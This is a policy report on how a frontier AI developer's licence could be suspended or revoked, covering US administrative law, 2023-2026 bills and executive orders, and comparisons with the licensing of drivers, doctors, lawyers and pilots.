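# Suspending or revoking a frontier AI developer's licence: graduated sanctions, hearings and models already in use

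## What suspension and revocation mean, and where frontier AI licensing stands

A licence is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. Governments license drivers, doctors and airlines, among others, and the body that grants a licence (the licensing authority) can usually suspend it for a time or revoke it altogether. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and company executives have discussed licences for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Any such scheme needs rules on who decides to withdraw a licence, how long the developer loses it for, and what happens to models that people are already using.

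The United States had no licence for frontier AI developers as of December 2026. This report must therefore draw on general licensing law, other regulated fields, and a few bills and orders that let the government stop a model without requiring anyone to hold a licence.

### The terms

American law starts from the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. The National Archives' text of the Act defines a licence broadly, to include any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". So if Congress required frontier developers to "register", and an agency could make a company's business unlawful by striking it off the register, the registration would almost certainly count as a licence.

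The act also defines "licensing", which covers the grant, renewal, denial, limitation, amendment, conditioning, suspension, withdrawal, annulment and revocation of a licence. It does not define these words individually, so lawyers take their meaning from usage and from the statutes of each field.

A licence condition is a limit or duty attached to a licence that otherwise stays in force. For example, an authority might let a developer keep selling a model, but only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. A suspension temporarily stops the holder from using the licence, and the holder expects to resume once the period ends or once it proves that it has fixed the fault. A revocation ends the licence, and the former holder must apply for a new one with no assurance of success. In AI, the practical difference between the two can be small because leading developers replace their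 best models every few months, so a company returning from a two-year suspension might have only outdated models that nobody wants to buy.

Non-renewal means that the authority declines to issue a new licence when a fixed term ends. It can have the same effect as revocation without any accusation of wrongdoing. Under section 558(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a holder who applies for renewal properly and on time keeps the licence for a continuing activity until the agency makes a final decision, so a federal agency cannot let such a licence lapse by failing to act on the application.

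The same section requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts, and a chance to show or achieve compliance, before it opens proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The section makes exceptions for wilful breaches and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An emergency suspension, which takes effect before the holder has had a hearing, will normally rely on the safety exception. Section 558(c) treats suspension and revocation alike, so if Congress wanted different procedures or deciders for them, it would have to specify them in the AI statute.

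### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model can keep working after its developer loses the right to offer it, because the model is stored as files that can still be run.

Training produces a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how the model responds to whatever a user gives it. People can copy weights like any other data, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training, which is the expensive part. The weights stay on the developer's computers during a suspension and remain worth stealing. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, supports security duties in its *Advanced AI Framework* partly because a model that is safe to deploy stops being safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it. A suspended developer would still have to guard its weights, perhaps with less money coming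 in to pay for security.

A hosted model is one that users reach over a network while the weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. Whoever runs the servers can cut off every user, or only one customer or country, so a suspension order can be enforced. The order may have to cover several companies, since a developer can place copies of the same model with more than one cloud provider. It will also affect businesses that have built products on the model and had no part in the breach.

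The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. An authority could forbid the developer to publish its next model or to keep distributing this one from its own site, but it could not recall the copies already on other people's machines, some of them abroad and some altered by their new owners. The most important decision about these models therefore comes before release, and a licensing regime that relied on later suspension would have little control over them.

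### How the idea of an AI licence developed

The proposal reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that regulators would need safety standards, registration and reporting to show them what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Its options for securing compliance included licensing and enforcement powers for a supervisory authority. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies building the most sophisticated general-purpose models. A later bill in the 118th U.S. Congress would have set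 up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing. None of these proposals became law.

Anthropic argued for lighter regulation during those years. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed statute would probably have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. The company therefore backed laws, such as California's SB 53, that required developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks he regards as proof that the risks have arrived.

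He now wants a regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment.

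Amodei's scheme is close to licensing, but the government would judge models, and a company would not need permission to become a developer. The possible remedies in Anthropic's framework include a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects its violations. This is effectively a suspension, because the company can deploy new models again once it fixes the violations. In extreme cases the agency could also restrict models already in use. None of the listed remedies corresponds to revocation. The licences that Anthropic does discuss are for outside evaluators, as one possible way to ensure they are qualified.

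### Where American law stood in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about a week before Amodei's essay. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also bars reading these provisions as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed signing a different draft. According to The Washington Times (2026), that draft proposed government prescreening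 of AI products, which would also have been voluntary.

The disclaimer controls only how officials may read one section of one order. It does not bind Congress, and another clause preserves any powers the agencies already have by statute. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records, though Anthropic held no licence to suspend.

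The bill in Congress that most clearly continues the efforts of 2023 is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the Senate that September. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. The sanction is in section 4(b): "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" in interstate or foreign commerce "unless that person is in compliance" with those duties. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

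This resembles a licence because the right to deploy depends on good conduct. But nobody issues a permission, so the Secretary of Energy has none to withhold, suspend or revoke. A developer that joins the programme and answers the Secretary's requests may deploy its model even if the tests go badly. The bill mentions licensing only in a list of topics for a report, which the Secretary would send to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The report would make recommendations on "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". Two senators who had called for a licence in 2023 were asking for recommendations on licensing by 2025.

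The bill's definition of "deploy" also shows how awkwardly ordinary legal words fit AI models. To deploy a system is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer", expressly including open-source release. If the last quoted phrase refers to the people who get access, the ban covers hosted models. If it refers to the system, a hosted model arguably falls outside the ban, because its weights never leave the developer's custody. The sponsors surely intended the broader reading, but a company facing a fine of a million dollars a day would have a strong incentive to argue for the narrower one.

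Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September 2026. That month they told congressional leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). One title of a much larger AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has section headings that match those in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Baeza Garcia, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), described it as a stand-alone piece of a broader package, built around audits and transparency reports. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*, developers above certain revenue thresholds would register with the government, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The Commerce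 Department would license the auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the register would be public, would require companies to disclose who owns them, and would be the first federal list of frontier developers. As described, registration would serve more to identify developers than to give them permission to operate.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce "suspend or restrict" a frontier developer's activities when catastrophic risk is imminent, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). PolicyRisk gives the threshold for catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, and puts the civil penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $10 million. This emergency power would exist without an underlying licence, which leaves open what a company must do to have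 the restrictions lifted. A licensing statute would normally settle that question. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would also give the government emergency authority to order a shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

None of the leading bills, then, appears to create a developer's licence that an authority could suspend or revoke.

The Senate came closest to creating a general power to refuse a model's release. In September 2026 John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill imposing a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block the release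 of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators had not published a text or agreed who would run the tests, and by 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A voluntary accord followed, which gives authorities no licence to revoke.

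Other countries offer few examples to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked power to act on its own findings. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, so the review does not show whether the same is true there.

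### Objections to licensing

Many critics suspect that a licence mainly protects the companies that already have one. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones, and large firms tend to be involved when officials write the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* puts this charge to Amodei with a hypothetical in which brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that none ever reach the market. Axios had predicted such accusations in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published the day Amodei's essay appeared.

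The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposed duties would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects start-ups but does less for a well-funded challenger just above the threshold. It may do nothing for developers of open-weight models, since an authority that knows it cannot reverse a release has a strong reason to refuse it. Much also depends on whether the authority would suspend an incumbent. Officials may hesitate if half the economy runs on the company's models, and the critics would be right if new entrants struggled to get licences that incumbents could not lose.

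A second complaint is that licensing would slow research. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 against smothering American innovation, and that President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Amodei makes the argument more carefully in his own essay. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says that Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, and that a company given a rigid list of requirements can easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He would limit the government's power to four named dangers, and Anthropic would have an agency review at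 least once a year which developers the rules cover. These measures would limit the damage from a bad rule without improving the rule itself, and Congress can't amend a statute nearly as fast as a company can amend its own policy.

In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that testing and approval before each release will come under heavy pressure to finish quickly, and may be rushed. It would also miss models that a company does not release, which insiders can misuse and adversaries can steal. She would prefer regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Though she presents this as an alternative to approval before release, it fits a licence held by the developer fairly well, because a licensing authority can inspect licence holders at any time without waiting for a launch.

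The hardest objection to meet is the risk of political control, because a government that can cut off a company's income can seek favours from it, openly or implicitly. Amodei accepts that the power to block models needs protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic suggests several safeguards. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy, except that in an emergency it could impose provisional measures, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. It might have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk, and allowed to act only after one of a fixed list of violations, such as a missing report or an adverse finding by the independent evaluator. The drawback of this last restriction is that the agency could not respond to a danger the evaluator had overlooked.

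Defenders of licensing have a better argument from June 2026, when the government stopped two models without a licensing statute. Refusing to create a licence evidently does not deny political officials the power to stop a model. A licence would at least entitle the developer to written notice and a chance to comply before proceedings began. The value of that protection depends on the public safety exception in section 558(c), which a determined official could try to invoke every time.

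## How driving, medicine, law and aviation divide the two decisions

Federal law leaves each licensing statute to settle who suspends and who revokes, so Congress could have an agency suspend frontier developers' licences and a court revoke them. None of the four fields below quite follows that arrangement, although it would give the more serious decision to a more independent body. Doctors, lawyers and pilots each face a single body that can impose either sanction. British drivers face two, but the court usually imposes the temporary ban and the agency revokes the licence. It is more common to separate the people who bring a case from the people who judge it.

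### Driving

Each American state licenses its own drivers, and the rules differ. In a typical case, a driver fails or refuses a roadside breath test, and the state's motor vehicle agency can then suspend the licence through an administrative process separate from any prosecution. The agency must establish only a few facts, such as whether the police had grounds for the test and what the result was. The driver can ask the agency for a hearing and then take the matter to court. The US Supreme Court has allowed some of these suspensions to begin before the hearing.

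If prosecutors also win a conviction, the court may impose a suspension, or the conviction may require the agency to impose one. One drink-driving incident can therefore lead to two suspensions. The agency's initial suspension removes a possibly dangerous driver quickly, on limited proof, while the later one punishes an offence proved to the criminal standard. An acquittal doesn't always undo the agency's initial order, because the agency decided a narrower question.

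In Great Britain, courts disqualify drivers after convicting them, and the ban has no general upper limit. Disqualification works mostly like a suspension, but a ban of 56 days or more also ends the licence, and the driver must then apply for a new one. Many drivers can get the new licence without taking another test.

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, which acts for the Secretary of State for Transport, often revokes driving licences on medical grounds. A driver who develops epilepsy can lose the licence without having done anything wrong, and can usually apply again after a year without seizures. Someone who disputes the decision can appeal to a magistrates' court or, in Scotland, to the sheriff.

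The agency also revokes the licences of new drivers who break the rules early. According to the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the courts of England and Wales, a driver who collects six penalty points within two years of passing the test loses the licence automatically. The driver then needs a provisional licence, the kind that learners hold, and must pass another test. Under the provision of the 1995 Act headed *Revocation of licences and re-testing*, the Secretary of State has no discretion once the conditions are met, which usually means that a court has convicted the driver of an offence that carries compulsory points and the total has reached six.

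This affects what drivers can appeal. In Northern Ireland, which has a similar scheme, nidirect's *New drivers* says that drivers can appeal only against the conviction that brought them to six points. In Great Britain, section 5 of the *Road Traffic (New Drivers) Act 1995* allows the licence to be restored without a retest in certain cases where the driver is appealing. A driver who accepts the conviction but thinks revocation too harsh has no one to appeal to. Even after a driver passes the retest, the points usually stay on the licence for four years from the offence, according to nidirect.

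Some new drivers evidently prefer a court ban of a few weeks, after which they can drive again automatically, to the agency's sanction, which requires them to pass the test again. The Sentencing Council notes that a driver who is about to reach six points may ask the court for a disqualification instead, because a ban brings no points and so avoids the retest. The Council considers this generally inappropriate because it would defeat Parliament's clear intention. The same courts can also ban a dangerous driver for many years, which is far harsher than a short ban or a retest.

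British courts do not impose the sanction called "revocation" on drivers, and it is not always more serious than the one they do impose. The severity of either depends on how long the driver loses the licence and what they must do to get it back. The drafters of an AI statute would need to compare sanctions in the same way. They would also have to stop a developer from volunteering for a short suspension to avoid a revocation that would require it to prove its competence again.

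### Medicine

The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors in the United Kingdom and investigates complaints about them. It appoints case examiners to decide what should happen at the end of an investigation. They can close the case, give advice, issue a warning or refer the doctor to a tribunal, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) sets out. They can also agree undertakings, which limit the doctor's practice. They cannot suspend doctors or strike them off.

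Those powers belong to tribunals, which the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS) arranges. The MPTS is only partly separate from the GMC, because it is a GMC committee and the GMC pays for it. Tribunals consider even cases in which a doctor defies certain formal demands from the GMC. Under the *Medical Act 1983*, the GMC's registrar may refer such a case to the MPTS, which must then arrange for a tribunal to consider it.

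If the tribunal finds that a doctor's fitness to practise is impaired, it can attach conditions to the doctor's registration, suspend it or erase the doctor's name from the register. Section 35D of the *Medical Act 1983* caps a suspension at twelve months. When a tribunal reviews the case, it can extend the suspension by up to twelve months at a time under Part V of the Act, *Fitness to Practise and Medical Ethics* (2015). It can instead replace the suspension with conditions for up to three years. A long suspension therefore requires regular reviews and a fresh reason for each extension.

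Tribunals cannot erase a doctor from the medical register if the only problem is ill health or poor English. They can keep suspending the doctor, and after two years they can make the suspension indefinite. In British driving, by contrast, illness is a standard ground for revoking a licence. The difference probably arises because revoking a driving licence after a seizure implies no fault, whereas patients and colleagues would see erasure as a judgment on the doctor's character or competence. An erased doctor must also wait five years before applying to a tribunal for restoration, which would make little sense for someone who might recover in six months.

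While the investigation continues, a separate interim orders tribunal can restrict or suspend the doctor to protect patients. It doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. In November 2026 a doctor asked the High Court to overturn a GMC decision to send her back to this tribunal, and lost. *High Court clarifies threshold for GMC interim orders referrals* (Fitness to Practise News, 2026) reported that the GMC has to meet a lower threshold to refer a case than the tribunal does to impose an order. If an authority had to meet the higher threshold before referring a case, it would be making the tribunal's decision itself.

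Doctors can appeal against a tribunal's final decision to the High Court in England and Wales, or to its equivalents elsewhere. More unusually, the GMC can appeal when it thinks its own tribunal service has been too lenient. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, can too. The government proposes to keep the GMC's right of appeal and to add a right to appeal against interim measures, as the GMC (2026) noted in its response.

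Doctors' representatives object to both. *Reforming the GMC*, by Medical Protection, which defends doctors in these proceedings, concludes that the GMC's right of appeal is unnecessary because the Professional Standards Authority has won 88% of its appeals since 2016 and the GMC 70%. These figures don't prove this, because a body that appeals only in the clearest cases will have a high success rate, and the Authority might not have brought all the appeals that the GMC won. The objection to interim appeals is stronger. An interim order manages an immediate risk before anyone has established the facts, so an appeal court would have little to review, and the appeal could last for much of the time the order is in force.

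The government also wants to let case examiners suspend doctors or remove them from the register if the doctor accepts both the finding of impairment and the sanction. The examiner would decide on written evidence, and could refer the case to a panel if a hearing seemed more appropriate. The same arrangement already applies to physician associates and anaesthesia associates, two smaller professions that the GMC regulates, under an order that came into force in December 2024. Doctors convicted of certain serious crimes would lose their registration without a panel hearing, and could appeal directly to the High Court. These proposals are not yet law for doctors. The department's second consultation, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), opened on 3 December 2026 and runs until 11 February 2027.

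If the reform passes, whether a sanction needs a tribunal will depend on whether the doctor agrees to it, and no longer on its severity. An investigator could end a doctor's career with the doctor's consent, but even a brief suspension would need a tribunal if the doctor contested it. This saves hearings for disputed cases. It also puts pressure on doctors to accept an outcome that a tribunal might have rejected, particularly if they can't afford to be out of work while they wait for a hearing.

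American states license doctors through medical boards. The same board usually has its staff investigate a complaint, approves the charges and then decides whether to suspend or revoke the doctor's licence. In many states an administrative law judge hears the witnesses and proposes a decision, but the board makes the final decision, subject to appeal in the state courts. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about Wisconsin's board, the US Supreme Court held that combining investigation and judgment doesn't by itself deny a doctor due process.

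Supporters of the combined model can argue that it keeps decisions with people who understand medicine and avoids the cost of a second body. But board members who approved the charges may be reluctant to conclude that the charges were mistaken. A small authority for frontier AI would face the same choice between one body and two, with even fewer experts to divide between them.

### Law

Disbarment offers little support for moving only revocation from an agency to the courts, although it looks like the best precedent for having courts revoke licences. In most American states, a disciplinary counsel investigates and prosecutes lawyers, a committee or board hears the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the state's highest court imposes the serious sanctions, including suspension as well as disbarment. The court imposes both because courts admit lawyers to practice in the first place, and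 so play roughly the role that a licensing authority plays elsewhere.

For example, the 1995 version of the rules in Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Rules of Disciplinary Procedure* required a trial court that disbarred or suspended a lawyer to order the lawyer to hand over the licence, unless it stayed the judgment. In both cases the court also had to forbid the lawyer to practise, so a lawyer who continued would be defying a court order as well as breaking professional rules.

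Suspension and revocation differ more in their legal effect than in their procedure. When the Louisiana Supreme Court amended its disciplinary rules, it explained that a suspended lawyer "remains a lawyer" and keeps the licence but may not use it. A disbarred lawyer loses the licence. Suspension in Louisiana could last at most three years, and the amendments allowed the court to disbar a lawyer permanently.

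The District of Columbia also caps suspensions at three years. The *DC Bar Disciplinary Rules* list disbarment, suspension, censure, reprimand and informal admonition, along with probation of up to three years, which can replace another sanction or accompany it. A suspended lawyer may resume practice when the period ends, unless the court's order requires the lawyer to prove rehabilitation first.

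Returning to legal practice is much harder after disbarment than after suspension. Standards published by the North Dakota Courts recommend considering no application for readmission until five years after disbarment. The applicant should then have to pass the bar examination and prove rehabilitation and fitness to practise. For suspension, the same standards recommend that the lawyer have to wait no more than three years before applying for reinstatement. The examination is a larger difference than the gap between three years and five, which I think is deliberate only in that it keeps the lighter sanction from overlapping with the heavier one.

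The American Bar Association's *Model Rules for Lawyer Disciplinary Enforcement* (2020), which states can adopt or adapt, require "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities that decides most civil cases, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same standard applies to petitions for reinstatement and readmission, so evenly balanced evidence about a lawyer's honesty would not change whether the lawyer can practise, whether they are currently practising or disbarred.

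### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, it can also suspend or revoke their certificates after an inspection or other investigation, if it decides that air safety and the public interest require it. Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency better known for investigating accidents.

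In an ordinary case, the FAA first sends the certificate holder a notice of the charges. The federal regulation *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board* gives the holder 15 days to choose a response. The holder can surrender the certificate, answer in writing, ask for an informal meeting with an agency lawyer, or ask the FAA to issue the order so that the holder can appeal. The informal meeting is a small burden, and it lets the agency discover a mistake before it issues an order.

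An administrative law judge at the NTSB hears the appeal first, and the FAA's order serves as the complaint, according to the NTSB's *Description of the Airman Appeals Process*. The FAA must show that a violation more likely than not took place, according to its enforcement manual (FAA (2022)). The Board is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact. It can uphold, change or reverse the order, or replace a suspension or revocation with a fine.

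In 2012 Congress removed a requirement that the Board follow the FAA's published guidance on sanctions unless it found the agency's interpretation arbitrary or unlawful. A tribunal that must accept the prosecutor's view of the right penalty can decide only the facts independently. Either side can take the case to a federal appeals court, but the FAA may do so only if it decides that the Board's order would seriously harm the agency's work. The court must accept the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

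An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold, so a pilot can keep flying until the Board decides. But in an emergency, the FAA can make the order effective at once by telling the Board that safety requires it. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board must answer within five days. A grounded airline should therefore know within about a week whether it can fly during the appeal. The Board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of its filing.

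The FAA can use this emergency power to revoke a certificate as well as suspend one, and it can defend the decision afterwards, so revocation need not wait for the end of a long process. The holder is protected by a fast, independent review. For some revocations, such as when the FAA finds that an airline's owner knowingly dealt in counterfeit aircraft parts, the holder cannot file the 48-hour petition but can still make an ordinary appeal.

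The section sets no maximum length for a suspension. Under another rule in the eCFR, a suspended pilot normally cannot apply for any new certificate until the suspension ends, while a pilot whose certificate the FAA has revoked must wait a year. *Requalifying for a pilot certificate after revocation*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that the pilot must meet the requirements for a new certificate but can count flying experience from before the revocation, and must repeat only the training that has to be recent. The pilot must also retake the tests, because the FAA has withdrawn its confidence in the pilot.

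### The fields compared

| Field | Who investigates | Who suspends | Who revokes | Longest suspension | Appeal | Way back after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, US states | Police and motor vehicle agency | Agency, or court after conviction | Agency or court, depending on the state | Varies by state | Agency hearing, then court | Usually a new application |
| Driving, Great Britain | Police; licensing agency for medical fitness | Court, by disqualification | Licensing agency | No general maximum | Higher court for a disqualification; magistrates or sheriff for medical revocation; new drivers can contest only the conviction | Evidence of recovery, or a retest for new drivers |
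| Medicine, UK | GMC | Tribunal | Tribunal, by erasure | 12 months at a time; can become indefinite in health and language cases | High Court or equivalent | Application to a tribunal after five years |
| Medicine, US states | State medical board | Board | Board | Varies by state | State courts | Varies by state |
| Law, US states | Disciplinary counsel | Usually the state's highest court | Usually the same court, by disbarment | Often three years | Usually nothing above that court within the state | Often five years, then proof of fitness |
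| Aviation, US | FAA | FAA | FAA | None in the statute | NTSB, then federal appeals court | For pilots, a new application after one year |

Driving, medicine, law and aviation use different names for the two sanctions, but the purpose of each is fairly consistent. Authorities revoke a licence when they no longer believe the holder is fit to have it. They suspend it when the holder has committed a fault that seems curable, or when there is a risk that nobody has yet had time to assess. A court that suspends a lawyer for six months for neglecting clients still regards them as a lawyer, and an interim tribunal may suspend a doctor who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

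The British rule that revokes a new driver's licence at six points fits this pattern least well. Two ordinary speeding offences can add up to six points, which hardly proves that somebody is unfit to drive, and many drivers return within months. The rule can be reconciled with the pattern if a new driver's competence is treated as provisional, so that six points cancel the evidence of the first test. That reasoning might suit AI developers better than motorists. If an authority licensed a company because its safety procedures had passed an evaluation, and the evaluation later proved unreliable, the authority could revoke the licence without finding that the company had behaved badly.

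The fields differ most in how long a suspension can last without review. A British tribunal must review a suspended doctor's case within a year. An American court can suspend a lawyer for three years with no review in that time. The aviation statute sets no maximum, so in principle a suspension could last until the certificate was worthless. A maximum forces the authority to decide at some point whether to restore the licence, extend the suspension or revoke. Without one, an agency can in effect revoke a licence without proving unfitness. For AI, the maximum would probably have to be much shorter than a year, because models go out of date so quickly.

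In driving, whether an agency or a court decides seems to depend on the kind of question. An agency can settle medical fitness and breath-test results from records, but only a court can find someone guilty of a crime. Where the same evidence bears on both suspension and revocation, as it does for doctors, lawyers and pilots, a single decider hears it once and chooses the sanction. There is a practical case for using a single decider for AI developers too. If one body could suspend a developer's licence and only another could revoke it, the authority would have to choose the sanction before anyone had heard the evidence, and a case that turned out worse than expected would have to start again.

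### From a person to a company

Most of these rules were developed for individuals, but aviation shows that the legal procedure transfers easily to large companies. Notice of the charges and an independent judge don't depend on the licence holder being a person. Under the FAA's rule, pilots, airlines and manufacturers get the same notice, the same 15 days and the same appeal to the NTSB.

The idea of fitness transfers less well to AI developers. A doctor's competence and honesty belong to one person, and a tribunal can watch that person give evidence. A company's fitness depends on its managers, its procedures and how much it spends on safety, all of which can change while its name stays the same. A developer can therefore correct a fault faster than a person can, by replacing the executives responsible or giving its safety staff power to stop a release. But the authority has less reason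 to assume that a company with a good record is still run the way it was when it earned that record.

When a company such as an airline is closed, its managers can also register a new one, whereas a disbarred lawyer remains disbarred at any firm. To address this, when the FAA revokes the certificate of an airline, training centre or repair station, its staff identify the people who controlled the operation and materially contributed to the revocation. The agency gives them notice and a chance to contest the finding, then records it in its enforcement database. It may later refuse a new company's application if the company proposes to give one of them a similar position.

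An AI statute would need something like this, but it would have to cover sales of model weights as well as the people involved. When an airline closes, its managers take their experience with them, but its aircraft still need crews, maintenance and a certificated operator. The managers of a closed AI developer could sell the weights to another company, which could run the same model within days.

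The usual tests for regaining a licence have no obvious equivalent for companies. A new driver who loses a licence retakes the driving test, and a disbarred lawyer retakes the bar examination. Both tests already exist. An authority could have a developer's models and security evaluated again, but this would test only the company's current arrangements. The authority might have no way to test whether management would keep them after the inspectors left. Waiting periods would also affect a company differently. A pilot can refresh old skills after a year away, but a developer that earns nothing for a year will probably lose its researchers to competitors.

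The largest difference is in who else a suspension harms. When a tribunal suspends a surgeon, the hospital finds another, and the patients may be safer. When an agency grounds an airline, it strands passengers and leaves blameless employees without pay, but other airlines fly the same routes. When an AI developer is suspended, its customers might find no other model that does quite the same job, or the alternatives might be unable to take on so many new users at once. An authority that hesitated to suspend for that reason would need sanctions that stop the dangerous activity without shutting down the rest of the company's work.

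## Choosing what is licensed and matching the sanction to the breach

An authority can suspend only what it has licensed. If an AI statute licensed only companies, every suspension would close a whole company, unless the statute also allowed partial suspensions. If it licensed models separately, the authority could stop a dangerous model while the developer's other products kept running. The statute's drafters would therefore decide how precisely the authority could target its sanctions.

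### What the licence covers

A licence could cover a company, a training run, a model or a deployment, meaning the use of a model for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

| The licence covers | A suspension would stop | It would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| A company | All the work that requires the licence, which could include training, releases and service to customers | Copies of the weights that other people hold |
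| A training run | One large run, planned or under way | Every finished model, and runs too small to need a licence |
| A model | Customers' use of that model, and the developer's own use if the statute covers it | The developer's other models, and the training of a successor |
| A deployment | One use, such as sorting patients in a hospital | The same model everywhere else |

A licence for training runs would let the authority act earliest. The authority could stop a run before a dangerous model existed, and no customers would lose a service. Developers save copies of a partly trained model as they go, so a paused run can resume later, and the pause would mainly cause delay and leave computing power idle. But the authority would have to judge the danger from the developer's plans and tests of an unfinished model.

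Licensing each model separately works well when testers or users find a fault in one model. The statute would need to define when two models count as the same, or a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name. A definition that covered every model derived from the suspended one would also cover the repaired version, so the authority would need a quick way to approve repairs.

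*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes the narrowest licence. It would cover a model together with its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, its shutdown controls and its intended use. Assessors would score each deployment on risk, alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend), effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In the default scheme for dangerous uses, the lowest score would have to reach a threshold for that country and field. The outcome would be approval, approval with conditions or refusal. It would be recorded in a signed electronic certificate, and hospitals, ports and insurers could check whether the certificate was still valid.

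The certificate would be useful under any kind of licence, because customers need to know quickly when a model has lost its permission. Licensing every deployment is much less practical, because people use a general-purpose model in far more ways than an authority could assess one by one. Deployment licences are realistic only for a few dangerous settings, such as controlling a power grid.

Even so, an authority that licensed only models would miss some dangers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) discuss agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. They argue that rules built around a discrete model or system will probably fail to address risks that arise in use. In one of their examples, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's own offices, but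 at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but a test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to them, and an authority that relied on such a test might license a model for settings where it fails.

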